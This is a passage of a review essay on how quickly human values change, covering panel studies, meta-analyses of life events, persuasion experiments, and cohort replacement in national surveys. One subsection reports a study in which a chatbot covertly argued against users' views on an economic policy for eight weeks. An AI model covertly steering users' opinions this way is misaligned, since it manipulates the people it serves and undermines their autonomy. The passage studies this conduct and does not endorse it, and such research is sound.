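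We also can't tell from the amount of change what causes it. Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, points out that adults would change little if early experience had fixed their outlook, but also if their jobs, friends and surroundings stayed much the same. In the second case, the low rate would be partly due to their circumstances. This matters for any claim that adults resist change by nature, though not for a description of how much their answers change.

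### Longer panels find lasting change

*Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used longer panels and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. It analysed 428 measures from six panels in five countries and found strong evidence that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout adult life. These changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuated substantially from year to year.

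Lersch added a third model to the comparison. Like the Dutch growth model, it gives each person their own straight-line trend. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that this model did best on 297 of the 428 measures, the settled model on 112, and active updating in its original form on none. The other 19 measures were inconclusive. Some of the panels were far longer than the American one, with up to 18 surveys over as many as 36 years.

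Kiley and Vaisey both co-wrote that later paper, which argues that the two sides mostly agree on the facts. Kiley and Vaisey had found some updating on 108 of 183 questions, and Lersch had found none on about a quarter of the measures. The dispute arose because both sides sorted questions into those with any change and those with none. With enough people and enough years, almost every question will show some change.

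To measure how much people change, Edelmann and colleagues fitted a trend to each person's answers, using 609 questions from seven panels, and divided the variance into three parts. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55% to 70% of the variance, fluctuation for 22% to 37%, and lasting change within people for only 3% to 8%. With fluctuation excluded, lasting change made up about 9% of the remaining variance for the median question and at most 26% for any question. Religious identification and views on gender roles were among the most stable topics, while life satisfaction and confidence in particular leaders were among the least stable.

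Edelmann and colleagues report that people in Lersch's study changed by about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years on average. If a typical person changed by that much, lasting change would make up well under 1% of the non-fluctuating variance, not 9%. The 0.07 is more likely an average in which increases and decreases cancel out, as they did for stimulation in the oldest Dutch generation.

The straight-line assumption can also hide lasting change. Someone who becomes more adventurous for five years and then slowly returns to their old outlook has changed twice in a lasting way, but a straight line through all the answers is nearly flat, so the model counts both changes as fluctuation. The German activists' average openness to change also reversed, falling for ten years and then recovering.

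### A yearly rate from the Dutch panel

The Dutch correlations allow a rough estimate of how much a typical person's values change in a year once fluctuation is out of the way. Suppose that each answer is the sum of a lasting position and a fluctuation, and that a person's fluctuation in one survey is unrelated to that in any other. Let R be the share of the variance in answers that comes from lasting positions. Let s be the correlation between people's lasting positions one year apart, and suppose it is the same every year. The correlation between answers given t years apart is then R × sᵗ, and the first and last rows of the table above give two equations:

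After one year: R × s = .532

After twelve years: R × s¹² = .441

Dividing the second equation by the first removes R and leaves s¹¹ = .829, so s = .983. Putting that into the first equation gives R = .54. On these assumptions, a little over half of the variance in people's answers reflects lasting differences between them, and the rest is fluctuation. The lasting differences are very stable from one year to the next.

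The amount of change can be calculated from this correlation. If the unit is the standard deviation of people's lasting positions, their variance is 1 in both years, and the variance of the one-year change is 1 + 1 − 2s, or 2 × (1 − .983) = .034. The square root is 0.18, so a typical person's lasting position on a value moves up or down by about 0.18 between-person SD in a year, relative to other people. If the changes follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people change by less than that and half by less than 0.12.

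Applying the same formula directly to the one-year correlation gives a variance of 2 × (1 − .532) = .936, or a typical change of 0.97 SD. The SD here is the spread of the answers themselves, including fluctuation. The lasting change is about 0.14 of the same SD, so the direct calculation overstates it about sevenfold.

Some lasting change must have happened between 2008 and 2020. The correlation between people's answers falls from .53 after one year to .44 after twelve, whereas a pure settled dispositions model, which assumes no lasting change and treats the entire 0.97 as fluctuation, predicts the same correlation at both intervals. Unusually erratic answers in 2008 or 2020 don't explain the fall, because the 2008 answers correlate .532 with those of the following year and the 2020 answers .525 with those of 2017, and both figures are ordinary for this panel.

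The result depends little on the choice of correlations. A curve fitted to all seven gives 0.19 SD a year. The formula strictly calls for ordinary correlations and Leijen and colleagues used rank correlations, but converting them changes the result by less than 0.01.

Lasting change in the individual values ranges from about 0.16 SD a year for hedonism and achievement to 0.21 for stimulation and security. Power shows why the correction matters. It had the lowest correlation of the nine after twelve years (.377), and Leijen and colleagues describe it as the least stable value. But its correlation was only .449 after one year, so most of the apparent instability is fluctuation, and its lasting change is an unremarkable 0.18 SD a year. Stimulation had an above-average correlation after twelve years (.466), but it comes out as the fastest-changing of the nine because its correlation after one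 year was .595.

Among Millennials the average correlation after twelve years was .340, compared with .465 among Baby-boomers. If both groups' answers were as reliable as those of the whole sample, Millennials would have changed by about 0.28 SD a year and Baby-boomers by about 0.16. That assumption is very uncertain. The oldest generation's correlation was also fairly low, at .399, and Leijen and colleagues suggest that cognitive decline may have made some of its members answer less reliably.

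Several of the assumptions could bias the estimate. If a person misunderstands an item in the same way every time, their answers look more stable, so true positions may change more than the estimate suggests. Dropout from the panel may have the same effect. The method also leaves out any shift that everyone shares, but even for the fastest-changing group averages, which move about 0.06 SD a year, including that shift would raise the estimate only from 0.18 to 0.19.

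The most important assumption is how people's values change over time. A constant yearly correlation means that lasting changes come in small steps whose directions are largely unrelated. Many of them therefore cancel out, which is why the calculation gives 0.61 SD over twelve years, far less than twelve times the yearly 0.18 SD. The growth model of Leijen and colleagues instead assumes that each person changes in a straight line. The spread of its individual slopes, averaged over the nine values, implies almost the same typical change over twelve years, 0.60 SD, but only 0.05 SD per year, because each year contributes a twelfth of the total.

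| Time between measurements | Small steps in varying directions | Straight personal trends |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.05 SD | 0.004 SD |
| One year | 0.18 SD | 0.05 SD |
| Ten years | 0.56 SD | 0.50 SD |
| Twelve years | 0.61 SD | 0.60 SD |

The two assumptions give similar estimates of change over a decade, but their estimates for a month differ by a factor of more than ten. The data fit steady trends slightly better, since the correlation after three years is .525 and constant decay predicts .514, but a difference that small could be chance. People probably change in both ways. The figure of about 0.6 SD over twelve years is therefore much more reliable than any yearly rate, and 0.18 SD a year is the typical change only if people don't move steadily in one direction.

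### How a short panel can miss slow change

Given the same numbers, the results of the short and long panels can both be right. Suppose a four-year panel, with interviews two years apart, followed people whose values changed at the Dutch rate of 0.18 SD a year and whose answers fluctuated as much as Dutch answers did. The correlation would be .523 between consecutive interviews and .505 between the first and the last. Entering these correlations into Kiley and Vaisey's equation gives φ = .53.

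So people whose values really are changing would produce a weight, φ, barely above the .5 of people whose values never change. With 2,259 respondents, as for the abortion question, the difference between the weights on the first and second answers would be about one standard error, and the test would usually class the value as settled. If the three interviews were spread over twelve years, φ would rise to .57 and the difference to more than two and a half standard errors. Extra surveys also help, because fluctuation averages out. Edelmann and colleagues found this in real data, where leaving out each participant's last survey reduced the share of variance that came from lasting change for most questions.

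*Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, a conference paper presented in August 2026, instead measures how much allowing for systematic change, rather than assuming a stable baseline, improves predictions of a person's unseen answers. This guards against a weakness in calculations that fit and test a trend on the same answers. A personal trend fitted to a handful of noisy answers partly fits the noise, so it describes those answers better than it predicts new ones. For several attitude questions in a long British panel, allowing for systematic change did little to improve prediction.

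People's values can change considerably over time even if accounting for a year of change barely improves predictions of their answers. At the Dutch rate of small steps, someone who knew exactly where each person stood on a value today could explain about 52% of the variance in next year's answers. Knowing where each person would stand next year would raise that only to 54%, because fluctuation accounts for the rest. For answers twelve years from now, the figures are 36% and 54%. Lasting change is therefore hard to distinguish from fluctuation after one year, but after twelve it reduces the variance that could be predicted by a third.

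## Life events, interventions and persuasion

Average values changed slowly in the Dutch and German panels, which followed people through mostly uneventful times. Values can change faster during a war or a recession, and experimenters have deliberately changed them in half an hour. How fast human values change therefore depends on what people are going through.

### Thirty-five studies pooled

In *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, Pop and David (2026) combined 35 studies that measured values before and after an event, an intervention or a stretch of time. They sorted the values into Schwartz's four broad categories. The table gives the shifts, measured in standard deviations of participants' answers, with the number of samples in parentheses. Pop and David left out combinations with fewer than two samples and shifts they could not distinguish from zero.

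| | Conservation | Openness to change | Self-enhancement | Self-transcendence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War or terrorism | 0.94 (3) | | | |
| Regional economic events | 0.79 (2) | 0.23 (2) | 0.37 (2) | 0.20 (2) |
| Deliberate interventions | | | 0.50 (3) | 0.51 (6) |
| Education | 0.32 (9) | 0.23 (10) | 0.29 (11) | 0.31 (11) |
| Emigration | 0.22 (4) | 0.21 (3) | 0.20 (3) | |
| Passage of time alone | 0.46 (7) | 0.36 (6) | 0.28 (7) | 0.37 (8) |

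At face value, conservation shifts twice as much with war or terrorism as with time alone. It seems plausible that people in danger come to care more about safety. But the figures are hard to use as a benchmark.

The biggest problem is that the figures probably don't show whether values rose or fell. Pop and David started with no hypothesis about which way values would move, and they seem to have pooled the sizes of the shifts regardless of direction. All eighteen figures are positive, even for categories on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. Read as increases, they would mean that time raises every category, although self-enhancement mostly fell in the adult panels, and that interventions raise self-enhancement and self-transcendence equally. But *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022), a review of 25 experiments, describes a task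 that raised whichever category it targeted and lowered the opposite one. The figures could also all be positive because participants chose higher ratings the second time, but it would be odd for this to happen after wars, university courses and emigration alike.

Ignoring the direction of change inflates the figures. Suppose researchers question one group of 50 people before an event and another group of 50 after it, and the event changes nothing. The two group means will still differ by chance, by about 0.16 SD on average, upwards in some studies and downwards in others. Over many such studies, the differences average out to about zero if the researchers keep the plus and minus signs, but to about 0.16 SD if they drop them.

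The studies also covered very different lengths of time, so the table can't be converted into yearly rates. Pop and David warn that ordinary change over time may explain part of every other effect. In their results, education and emigration are associated with smaller shifts in conservation values than time alone is. That would be strange if the periods were equal and events added to ordinary change. The results varied so much between studies that Pop and David rejected a single overall figure. They estimate that sampling error accounts for only about 2% of that variation.

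The figure for war comes from three samples that mix children and adults. Pop and David list its standard error as 5.847, which would make the figure meaningless, and they attribute the large error to small samples and mixed ages. A copying mistake is more likely, because the test statistic in the same row is also 5.847 and the listed variance implies a standard error of about 0.16. The shift is probably real, but three samples are too few to say how large it would be in another war.

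### Values under threat

Single studies show the direction of change more clearly. During the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon, young Israelis came to place more value on tradition, security and power, and less on benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, according to a summary in *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese*. The values that rose are adjacent on Schwartz's circle, as are those that fell. *Changes in values and well-being amidst the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland* (Bojanowska, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar shift among young Europeans in the 2008 financial crisis, except that benevolence rose. Self-direction and stimulation fell in that crisis, which is another reason not to read the table's positive figure for openness after economic events as an increase.

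*Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) followed an Australian panel and found that all four broad categories of values were stable over the three years before COVID-19. In April 2020, conservation was higher than before and openness to change was lower. By the end of that year, openness had recovered, while self-transcendence had fallen. The changes were larger among people who worried about the pandemic. In an account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers add that conservation had not returned to its earlier level. The recovery in openness was only partial, since people gave more weight to independence and intellectual pursuits but still less to pleasure.

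In this panel, a yearly average from 2017 to 2020 would overstate change in the quiet years and understate it during the pandemic. The study can't prove that the pandemic caused the changes, because it had no comparison group of Australians who lived through 2020 without it, but the timing and the link with worry make other explanations less likely.

Some reactions to events fade within weeks. In *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, Bojanowska and colleagues surveyed Polish adults before the first lockdown, two weeks into it and again two weeks later. People valued security and care for others more at first, but those increases had already shrunk by the last survey. Tolerance and respect for rules stayed higher. Finnish adolescents valued security more after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but its importance soon returned to its earlier level. A shift that disappears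 this quickly is fluctuation, even if a real event caused it and everyone in the sample shared it.

Individuals may also change while the average stays the same. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* (Vecchione, 2022) surveyed 187 people in July 2020, when infections were low, and again in November, during the severe second wave. Vecchione expected conservation to rise, but no category of values changed on average. People differed in how much they changed, and conservation tended to rise more among the quarter of participants whose finances had worsened since the pandemic began. The first survey took place five months into the Italian epidemic, which may have been too late to catch the main shift.

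*How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19* (Potocan and Nedelko, 2023) found a different pattern again among 85 Slovenian business students, whose ratings of all four value categories fell during lockdown and then moved back towards their earlier levels. The students still ranked the categories in the same order, so they may just have rated everything lower for a while.

### Marriage, work and other transitions

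A pandemic affects everyone at once, but people marry, lose jobs and have children at different times, so researchers can compare those who have gone through a transition with similar people who have not. If new parents become more conservative over five years, parenthood may be the reason, but the whole country may have moved the same way. Keskintürk therefore used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change among people who had not gone through the transition from the change among those who had. The analysis gave more weight to comparison people who were similar in age, sex, education and migration background to those who had gone through it.

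Keskintürk used four long-running panel surveys from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to estimate how marriage, the end of a marriage, a first child, a first job, unemployment and retirement each affect 40 measures of political belief. The median effect, ignoring direction, was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 240 estimates, 43 were statistically distinguishable from zero. Chance alone would produce about 12, so some of the effects are probably real, though most are tiny.

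Starting work was the main exception. It moved answers about immigration and about opportunities for foreigners by 0.08 to 0.10. On the question about foreigners, the effect was 0.13 among people with little interest in politics, 0.16 among those with moderate interest, and zero among the most interested. A few effects took years to appear, including those of marriage and parenthood on views about gender roles.

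People's beliefs did change during these years. Keskintürk fitted a trend to each person's answers to a question, and the median change was 0.14 on the same scale, though part of that is fluctuation. On average, transitions explain little of this change, although they may have had opposite effects on different people that cancelled out.

This finding concerns beliefs about topics such as public spending and immigration, so it may not apply to Schwartz values. It is still a reason for caution about the studies that Pop and David pooled, most of which compared people before and after an event. Without a comparison group, a researcher can easily mistake a change that would have happened anyway for an effect of a wedding or a degree.

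### Thirty minutes of arguing for kindness

Experimenters can assign an intervention at random, which gives them a comparison group from the start. In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) tried to raise benevolence in a single 30-minute session. They ran three experiments with a total of 142 undergraduates in the United States and Israel.

The students first read scientific evidence that caring about others benefits the person who does it, and that people are kinder on average than most of us realise. They then went through a checklist of helpful acts that nearly everyone performs, such as offering a friend a suggestion, and wrote about a time they had been helpful. Finally, they wrote an essay to persuade a panel of reviewers that benevolence is important. A control group did similar exercises about how flexible personality is.

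The order of the tasks matters because a student who has just ticked off a dozen kind acts has some reason, if only consistency, to conclude that kindness is important to them. The essay then requires the student to come up with the arguments, and people may find their own arguments more convincing than a lecturer's.

Russo and colleagues report a rise of 0.53 SD, with 0.43 SD remaining after four weeks. Students who had done the exercises were also more willing to volunteer to help others. Among Dutch Millennials, benevolence rose by 0.03 between-person SD a year, so the session appears to have produced about 18 years of ordinary change. That comparison is very rough, because researchers running before-and-after experiments sometimes divide by the spread of people's changes instead of the spread of their scores, and the two can differ a lot.

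The students may also have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted, since they had spent half an hour praising kindness and the control group had not. The same pressure might have encouraged them to volunteer. This explanation is less convincing for an effect that lasts four weeks, although students may remember what they wrote and want to stay consistent with it. Benevolence may also be easier to raise than other values. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* suggests that values people consider very important may be hard to change on purpose, with benevolence as a possible exception.

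In a simpler intervention, teenagers in school classrooms watched scenes from *Into the Wild*, a film about a young man who leaves a comfortable life for the wilderness, while a control group did a puzzle. Russo and colleagues report that the film group came to value stimulation, self-direction and universalism more, and conservation less. The shift was 0.40 SD for universalism and 0.53 SD for conservation.

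The teenagers filled in the second questionnaire after the film, when its hero was still on their minds. Russo and colleagues explain that a cue can make a value temporarily more prominent, so that people rate it higher if asked immediately, even if their longer-term priorities don't change. They think lasting change is more likely when an event happens gradually and repeatedly. Only two of the 25 experiments they reviewed had a follow-up weeks or months later, so the evidence that experimenters can shift people's values is far stronger than the evidence that the shifts last.

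### A chatbot that argued for eight weeks

Repeated exposure to persuasion can have little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

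Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 SD, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. A likely reason is that people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot unless asked, so the chatbot had few chances to argue covertly. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because they assign people to persuasive conversations, which a chatbot cannot force on its users.

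These figures measure opinions on one policy, not values. Suppose a woman supports a tariff because she cares about the security of factory workers. If a chatbot convinces her that the tariff will close factories, she may turn against it without any change in her values, because she still cares about the workers' security. Leijen and colleagues note that attitudes change more easily with circumstances than values do.

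Some of the experiments that Russo and colleagues review give a reason to doubt that 21 points is an upper limit on how far one conversation could move a value. Psychologists have proposed that widely shared values are "truisms", which people absorb while growing up and seldom have to defend. Someone who argues about taxes every week has answers ready on that subject, but may have none if a stranger attacks equality. In two experiments, people rated equality less favourably, and felt less sure of their rating, after reading an attack on it. In another, people who had written down arguments for or against equality before reading an attack on it then rated it 0.57 SD more important than a control group did. These effects came right after the reading, so they don't show that values are easier to change permanently. But they do make it unsafe to estimate how fast values change from how fast opinions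 change.

### Choosing between human rates

The Dutch panel's rates of change include the effects of life events. Over twelve years, its members married, divorced and lost jobs, and the panel began in the year of the financial crisis. The rates are averages over all of these events, which occurred about as often in the panel as they do in the Netherlands generally. It is reasonable to express such an average as a yearly rate.

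For an upheaval or an attempt at persuasion, a useful benchmark gives the size of the shift and how much of it remains after a stated time. A yearly rate doesn't work for a single intervention. A shift of 0.53 SD in half an hour would come to more than 9,000 SD a year, which is absurd, because the session ends and a second one would probably do less than the first.

Suppose an AI assistant's answers shift towards benevolence by 0.4 SD in a month, measured against the spread between people. The average Dutch Millennial would take about thirteen years to change that much, but the students' shift was still slightly larger than this four weeks after their exercises. The students are the closer comparison if users spent the month urging the assistant to be kinder, and the Dutch panel is closer if nobody tried to influence it. An evaluator who chooses between them after seeing the result can make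 the same shift look alarming or normal, so evaluators have to specify in advance whether their benchmark describes ordinary years, upheaval or deliberate influence.

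## Repeated surveys of whole societies

Most evidence on how whole societies change comes from surveys in which a new sample of people answers the same questions each time. These surveys measure populations rather than individuals, and a population's values can change even if nobody in it changes their mind.

### New samples, old questions

The US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey are the main examples. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, started the General Social Survey in 1972 and ran it almost every year until 1994, then every two years. NORC's *What's New in 2024* explains that the survey keeps its sampling method and old questions as constant as possible, so that differences between years reflect changes in the public rather than changes in the survey. The World Values Survey has run every few years since 1981, in rounds called waves. *Worldwide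 divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) counts 450,869 respondents in 105 countries over the first seven waves, with 76 countries taking part more than once. The eighth wave began in January 2024.

A woman who answered in 1990 will almost certainly not be in the sample in 2000, so the survey can't show whether she changed. If acceptance of divorce rises from 40% to 50%, one person in ten may have come to accept it, or three in ten may have done so while two in ten turned against it. These surveys can therefore measure mean-level change but not rank-order or profile stability. Exceptions include the General Social Survey panels that Kiley and Vaisey used. The Dutch part of the World Values Survey also has a panel, with interviews in 2012, 2020 and 2026, according to Boukes's project page *World Value Survey*.

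One advantage of new samples is that they include young adults and recent immigrants, whereas a panel's members grow older together and gradually drop out.

Few long-running surveys measure values in Schwartz's sense. The World Values Survey included ten Schwartz questions in its fifth and sixth waves, as *Supporting Information for Cultural Churn* notes, but most of the questions it has repeated for decades are narrower, such as whether divorce is ever justifiable or whether children should learn obedience. Answers to such questions can change while the values behind them stay the same.

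### The arithmetic of cohort replacement

A population's average answer can change through cohort replacement, as older generations die and younger ones with other values take their place. It can also change within cohorts, when people born at about the same time change their answers. The table shows an invented country with two generations of adults and a survey question on whether divorce is acceptable.

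| | Older generation | Younger generation | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults in 2000 | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Share of adults in 2020 | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Accept divorce in 2000 | 30% | 60% | 42% |
| Accept divorce in 2020 if neither generation changes | 30% | 60% | 51% |
| Accept divorce in 2020 if each generation rises by 10 points | 40% | 70% | 61% |

If neither generation changes its views, acceptance still rises by 9 points through replacement, because the younger generation makes up a larger share of the population than before. If acceptance also rises by 10 points within each generation, the total rise is 19 points.

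There is a limit to how fast replacement can change a country's views. In this country the younger generation's share of adults grows by 1.5 percentage points a year, roughly what we would expect if adult life lasts sixty-odd years. Multiplying that by the 30-point gap between the generations gives a rise in acceptance of divorce of 0.45 points a year, or 4.5 points a decade. Even if every younger adult accepted divorce and no older adult did, replacement would raise acceptance by only 15 points a decade.

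The two processes can also cancel out. If acceptance had fallen by 9 points in each generation, the national figure would have stayed at 42%. Replacement may cancel the effect of ageing in the same way. Adults in the Dutch and German panels came to care more about security or conservation with age. If every new generation starts adult life with the same values as the one before and then changes in the same way, the people who die will be more concerned with security than the people who come of age, and the society's average can stay the same even though every individual changes. A society's values can therefore change much more slowly than its members' values do on average.

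### Inglehart's slow and fast change

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart built a theory of value change on cohort replacement. *Cultural Evolution* (Inglehart, 2018) argues that people who grow up unsure of survival prioritize physical safety, economic safety and conformity, while people who take survival for granted care more about choosing how to live. Much of the generation born after the Second World War in Western Europe, North America, Japan and Australia grew up secure. As it replaced older generations, these societies gave more weight to free expression, gender equality and tolerance.

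If youth matters this much, values should change long after the conditions that cause them to change. Inglehart, Ponarin and Inglehart (2017), in *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast*, tested the theory on surveys conducted in eighty countries between 1981 and 2014. They estimate that changes such as the legalization of same-sex marriage came forty to fifty years after Western societies first reached high levels of security.

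Norms about gender equality, divorce, abortion and homosexuality also changed slowly at first, as younger generations replaced older ones. But according to Inglehart and colleagues, the new norms then passed a tipping point and began to spread much faster than generations replace one another. The proposed reason is conformity. People who want to fit in have a reason to disapprove of homosexuality while most others do, but a reason to tolerate it once tolerance seems to be the majority view, so people of all ages can change together.

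This is plausible, but conformity can explain slow change and fast change equally well. To test the theory, researchers would need to identify the tipping point from evidence other than the speed-up, such as what people believed their neighbours thought. Conformity also makes survey answers harder to interpret, because some people may have changed only what they were willing to tell an interviewer.

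*Emancipating Sexuality* (Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel, 2015) covers many of the same norms, combining acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce into a scale from 0 to 1. Across fifty societies, the average score rose by 0.10 in about 17 years. It rose by more than 0.05 in 37 of them and fell by more than 0.05 in five. In eleven postindustrial societies with data from both 1981 and 2008, the average rose by 0.20 between those years. The SD of individual scores across all the societies surveyed was 0.28, so the two averages rose by about 0.02 and 0.03 SD a year, respectively. Scores probably vary less within a single country, which would make the rates somewhat higher in that country's own SDs.

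In the same eleven societies, support for personal autonomy rose by 0.18, almost as much as acceptance of sexual freedoms, while support for gender equality rose by only 0.10. This counts somewhat against the claim that gender equality is one of a special group of fast-changing norms. However, the scales use different questions, and support for gender equality started higher than acceptance of sexual freedoms, so it had less room to rise.

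### Same-sex marriage and abortion in the United States

American support for same-sex marriage is probably the best-documented case of fast change. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports a rise from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022. In the General Social Survey, support rose at almost the same rate, from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016 (Rosenfeld, *Moving a Mountain*). Opinion has changed slowly on whether abortion should be legal under any circumstances, a question Gallup has asked since 1975 (Gallup, 2026). The table gives the changes over several periods.

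| Opinion | Period | Change | Points per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage should be legal (General Social Survey) | 1988–2016 | 11.6% → 59.2% | +17 |
| Same-sex marriage should be legal (Gallup) | 1996–2022 | 27% → 71% | +17 |
| Same-sex marriage should be legal (Gallup) | 2023–2026 | 71% → 65% | −20 |
| Abortion should be legal under any circumstances | 1975–2026 | 21% → 33% | +2.4 |
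| Abortion should be legal under any circumstances | 1991–2009 | 33% → 21% | −7 |
| Abortion should be legal under any circumstances | 2009–2022 | 21% → 35% | +11 |

Over half a century, opinion on abortion moved at about a seventh of the speed of opinion on same-sex marriage, but over the thirteen years from 2009 it moved at nearly two-thirds of that speed. The half-century rate is the net result of a long rise, a fall and another rise, so a society's rate of change should be given with its dates. The change in opinion on same-sex marriage is also not typical. Rosenfeld cites an earlier study by Page and Shapiro of American opinion from 1935 to 1990, which found that the average answer to most questions was stable.

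Replacement alone can't explain the rise in support for same-sex marriage. Support rose 17 points a decade, while replacement in the invented country could add at most 15, and the real gap between generations is much smaller than the 100 points assumed there. In Gallup's 2026 poll, support was 78% among people aged 18 to 34 and 52% among those 55 and over. At a turnover of 1.5% a year, this 26-point gap would add only about 4 points a decade. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), which used answers from 13,483 adults in 1988 and from 2004 to 2018, also attributes the rise mainly to change among people of all ages.

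The size of an age gap is a poor guide to how fast opinion changes. In the abortion poll, 48% of 18- to 34-year-olds thought abortion should be legal under any circumstances, compared with 22% of those aged 55 and over. That gap is also 26 points, yet opinion on abortion has changed far more slowly. The gap may be recent, or people may become less permissive as they age, in which case generational replacement would not change the average.

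Inglehart's first, gradual stage is hard to see in the American data. Keleher and Smith report that from 1973 to 1991, between 70% and 78% of respondents to the General Social Survey said that sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were always wrong. The figure had fallen to 57% by 2004, and *Public Attitudes Toward Homosexuality* (Smith, 2011) reports 44% for 2010. Opinion hardly moved for nearly two decades and then changed quickly. Generational replacement may still have made opinion more accepting in the first period, with the effect cancelled out by hardening opinion within generations. For the years after 1991, Keleher and Smith find that replacement and change across age groups both contributed substantially.

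The recent fall in support for same-sex marriage could partly reflect sampling error, since each Gallup poll has a margin of error of 4 points and the margin for a difference between two polls is nearly 6. But support fell at each poll after 2023, from 71% to 69%, 68% and 65%, and the share who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 62% in 2026. Most of the decline in support for same-sex marriage was among Republicans, whose support fell from 55% in 2022 to 37%, while Democrats' support stayed at 87%. Rapid change that spreads through conformity may be easier to reverse than change that comes from younger generations replacing older ones, especially if each party's supporters conform mainly to one another.

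*Measuring the dynamics of cultural values* makes a similar distinction using data from 109 countries. It finds that generational change is steady and persistent, while opinion change is rapid and transient. Opinion change accounts for most variation over short periods, and generational change accounts for most variation over long ones. Support for same-sex marriage fits neither description well, because it rose rapidly and most of the rise has lasted so far.

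Small differences in how a survey asks a question can look like years of change. In May 2004, Gallup asked about same-sex marriage after other questions on gay rights, and 42% were in favour. When it asked without those questions first, in March and July, support was 33% and 32%. That gap of 9 or 10 points equals more than five years of the long-term trend. The General Social Survey has a related problem, because people may answer a web form more frankly than an interviewer. According to its documentation, the survey interviewed people face to face until 2018, used the web in 2021 and mixed several methods in 2022.

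### Sensitive issues in eight countries

Many people find same-sex marriage hard to discuss, which might affect how opinion on it changes. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, examined 56 questions that the World Values Survey asked between 1981 and 2020 in Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. They expected views on sensitive subjects to change mainly through cohort replacement, because such views may be central to how people see the world and because people who avoid a subject seldom learn that others have changed their minds about it.

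To measure sensitivity, they asked 802 people in the eight countries how difficult most people in their country would find it to discuss each question. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide were rated among the most difficult topics in most countries. Some topics were sensitive in particular countries, such as corruption in Argentina and immigration in Sweden. The respondents came from online panels, so they aren't representative of their countries, but the ratings are plausible.

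Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey then fitted two models to the answers to each question in each country. The first predicts a person's answer from their birth cohort alone. The second also gives each cohort its own straight-line trend over the years. τ (tau) is the share of variance that the first model explains divided by the share that the second explains. A τ close to 1 means that trends within cohorts add almost nothing to the prediction, and a τ close to 0 means that they account for nearly all the variance the second model explains.

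Most answers had changed little in up to four decades. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey single out the questions on which the average moved by more than 0.8 SD, but a change of 0.8 SD over forty years is only about 0.02 SD a year. Answers to sensitive questions had not clearly changed more or less than others, but these questions tended to have a higher τ, with a predicted increase of about 0.15 for each one-SD increase in sensitivity. Questions with a low τ included many about child-rearing and confidence in institutions. In Argentina, for example, confidence in the courts changed within cohorts around the time of the trials of the military dictatorship.

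The title's claim about replacement is stronger than τ can support, because τ is not the share of a society's change that replacement causes. In the invented country above, replacement produced 9 of the 19 points of change, or 47%, but τ would be 0.92 if researchers interviewed equal numbers of people in 2000 and 2020. The generations start 30 points apart, so generation explains most of the variance in the answers even though more than half of the change took place within generations. A sensitive question could therefore have a high τ simply because generations disagree about it more.

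This also helps reconcile the findings on homosexuality. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey report a τ of about 0.67 for the American question on whether homosexuality is justifiable. They take this to mean that change within cohorts was considerable, though it could be read as meaning that replacement accounted for two-thirds of the change. The figure is compatible with the studies that attribute most of the American change to people of all ages changing their views.

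### The distance between a country and its own past

Single questions can't show how fast a whole culture changes. Kay (2023), in *Cultural change fast and slow*, adapted the cultural fixation index, a statistic for comparing two countries' answers to many questions at once, to compare one country's answers across waves of the World Values Survey. A later paper, *Cultural Churn*, applies the method to 71 countries between 1989 and 2022, using up to 145 questions.

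The index comes from population genetics, where it measures how much two populations differ. It is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common. For a yes-or-no question with equal samples, the basic formula is

F = (p₂ − p₁)² / [4p(1 − p)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares answering yes in the two waves and p is their average. If the share rises from 44% to 56%, F is 0.12² / (4 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.014. That happens to be the average score for the United States. The last column of the table uses the formula to convert each country's score into the shift that would produce it if every question were yes-or-no and close to evenly split.

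| Country | Pairs of waves | Average score | Equivalent shift per pair of waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1 | 0.004 | 6 points |
| Australia | 2 | 0.008 | 9 points |
| United States | 5 | 0.014 | 12 points |
| Japan | 4 | 0.020 | 14 points |
| China | 5 | 0.031 | 18 points |
| Egypt | 3 | 0.075 | 27 points |
| Latvia | 1 | 0.081 | 28 points |
| Rwanda | 1 | 0.084 | 29 points |

In the countries whose values changed most, the change over a few years was as large as the difference between two nations. Sampling error explains little of this change, since two samples of 1,000 people from an unchanged population would differ by only about 0.0005 on average.

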